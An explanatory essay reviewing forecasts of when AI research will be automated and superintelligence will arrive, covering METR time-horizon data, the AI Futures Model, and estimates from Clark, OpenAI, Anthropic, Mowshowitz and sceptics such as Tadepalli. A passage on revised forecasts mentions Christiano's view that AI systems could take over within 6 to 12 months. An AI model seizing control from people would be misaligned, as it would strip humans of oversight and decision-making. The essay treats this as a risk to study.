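Everyday work inside companies may be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would lag by about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Data on how staff use AI may understate what the models could do, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust dates based on benchmarks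 alone.

Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, used to think that AI could take over coding at a company once it had a horizon of three years at 80 per cent reliability. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

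### Extending the speed-up

Cotra's November 2026 extrapolation starts from the pace of research instead of the length of tasks. She writes that if the roughly tenfold gain in labour she inferred from METR's report keeps compounding, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as before. If it stays at that pace, the next twelve months will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months, they will bring a little over four years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, almost eleven. METR measured roughly one doubling, which is far too little to tell these cases apart.

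The pace may also have risen for reasons that will not compound, such as hiring or a change in training methods. Cotra's year seems more useful as a fast case than as a central estimate.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is weakest near full automation, because the work people still do is presumably the hardest to automate, and the trend so far doesn't show how quickly machines will learn to do it.

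### The AI Futures Model

The *AI 2027* team, now called the AI Futures Project, uses a computer model to forecast a series of milestones. The earliest is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until the summer of 2026, the model estimated the date of this milestone from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

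They prefer coding uplift. A simplified version of that method has three inputs and assumes that the gain from AI (the uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were that uplift stood at 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of his inputs affects the result.

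| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's guess) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |

These dates fall within two years of each other, so the method is less sensitive to its inputs than the time-horizon method is. However, it assumes that the last coding tasks will be automated as steadily as the earlier ones were.

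Forecasts based on horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. He had also done this in 2025, choosing 2030 when the team's older model gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

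The full model also covers what happens after coding. It includes growth in compute and staff, improvements in the AI's research judgement, and the training needed before a company can use a better algorithm. Its next major milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This comes close to full automation of AI research. The milestone after that is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

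The team's forecasts have moved a long way in one year.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most dramatic, because the milestone in it is harder to reach. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

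| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

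The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic over the same few months. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, or METR overestimated it, most of the dates are too early.

The February date also rests on very few simulations. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so filtering out the simulations that don't match that speed-up discards almost all of them. The few that remain are a good guide to what comes next if they match because they happen to contain the right explanation. They could also match for the wrong reasons, since a model that gave the outcome such a low probability may have the wrong structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

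Early in 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model with deliberately cautious assumptions. Its median date for AI doing 99 per cent of AI research was about 2032. The model predates the reported speed-up at Anthropic, so the same method would presumably give an earlier date now.

### Expert judgement

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he gave a 30 per cent chance for 2027. Together, the figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening during 2028 is about 43 per cent.

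Clark bases this view on many benchmarks taken together. Besides coding scores, he cites MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions on which the best score rose from 17 to 64 per cent in sixteen months. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent and human developers 51 per cent. He concludes that AI may already be able to automate all of the engineering. He is less sure how much of the research it can automate, but thinks the engineering could be enough even if AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. He expects someone to demonstrate the full process on a smaller model first, within a year or two of his essay, because frontier models cost far more and take the work of many more people.

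OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and says it has built one. Its next goal is a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman has said the company may miss it. Such targets show where a company is putting its money and staff, but companies also set them to motivate people and attract investors.

Anthropic predicted an even earlier date, early 2027, for "powerful AI", Dario Amodei's term for systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called it unlikely to come true.

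Clark, Altman and Amodei all stand to gain if investors believe that the technology is about to become much more valuable. They also know things that outsiders don't. Clark writes that he relied mainly on public information and came to his view reluctantly, so readers can check most of his evidence. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but it campaigns for a slowdown and became known for a scenario in which AI advances quickly.

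Other observers also revised their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows the work down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual take-off, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

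Broader groups of researchers disagree much more about timing. The 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 did not agree on when AI research would be automated, though 20 named its automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 described a similar path, in which AI first masters coding and then research. Seventeen also expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If they do, the public might learn of full automation some time after it happens.

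AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. For the automation of every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can do every job. The 69-year gap shows that many researchers had no settled view. The survey also predates most of the progress described here.

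### Why some people expect longer

Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed the findings of METR's report, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have read too much into it. He mainly objects that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute, and a company whose researchers became more productive would have strong reason to give them more. In one model he uses, doubling the usual level of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

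He also doubts the reported gains in labour. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this answer corresponds to AI making them about 1.3 times as fast.

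That figure understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI asked for a comparison with GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025, rather than with working without AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher. But the answers are evidence against a tenfold gain at OpenAI, unless GPT-5.2 already provided most of it. Tadepalli's point about experimental compute is stronger, and Anthropic could settle it by publishing the figures.

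Tadepalli mostly disputes the 2027 date, while others expect a wait of ten years or more. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Patel that AI agents able to work like human employees were about a decade away, because current agents could not learn continually from experience and still failed in too many ordinary ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

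The supply of compute gives another reason to expect either an early date or a late one. *METR Time Horizons* describes the view that companies might reach human-level AI while they are still rapidly buying more chips. They can't keep buying at this rate for long, because after 2030 each further step would cost trillions of dollars. If AI research isn't automated by then, progress could depend on years of small gains in efficiency. On this view, a forecaster should put a lot of probability on the next few years and much of the rest on a long period after that, so a single median date can be misleading.

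Most people who say "never" mean that there will be no intelligence explosion, not that AI research won't be automated. François Chollet expects a machine's surroundings to limit it however well it designs its successors, and David Thorstad thinks growth would run into diminishing returns. Either could be right even if AI systems did all AI research by 2028.

### What the dates refer to

Mowshowitz lists several events that people use to set "the" date, including the arrival of a capable system, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Forecasters who seem to disagree by years may be predicting different events.

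| Forecaster | Event | Date and probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030, surprised if outside | Hardware trends |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The singularity | 2045 | Hardware trends |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| Kwa (2026) | AI does 99% of AI research | Median about 2032 | Model |
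| Clark | AI could build its successor without people | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Judgement |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, a goal | Company target |
| Todd | Near-full automation at Anthropic | End of 2027, "plausibly" | Trend |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Model and trends |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI matches top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Model and trends |
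| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | By about November 2027, if gains compound | Trend |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Judgement |

The step from automated research to superintelligence causes the most confusion. In the AI Futures Model, this step is more of the same research, so evidence for automated research is also evidence for superintelligence. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step because they expect a shortage of data in fields outside AI research, and that METR's report has no bearing on whether that shortage will occur.

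One way to separate the questions is to ask them conditionally. For the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Forecasters could answer this even if they thought 2027 was far too early.

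In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) likewise treats the two questions separately. He now expects full automation much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. The evidence supports this difference because METR studied how fast research is going now, while compute is still growing, whereas an explosion depends on whether research would keep accelerating if compute stayed fixed.

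Most of the dates in the table also don't account for politics. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow the work down, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2035 won't be evidence that the forecasters misjudged the technology.
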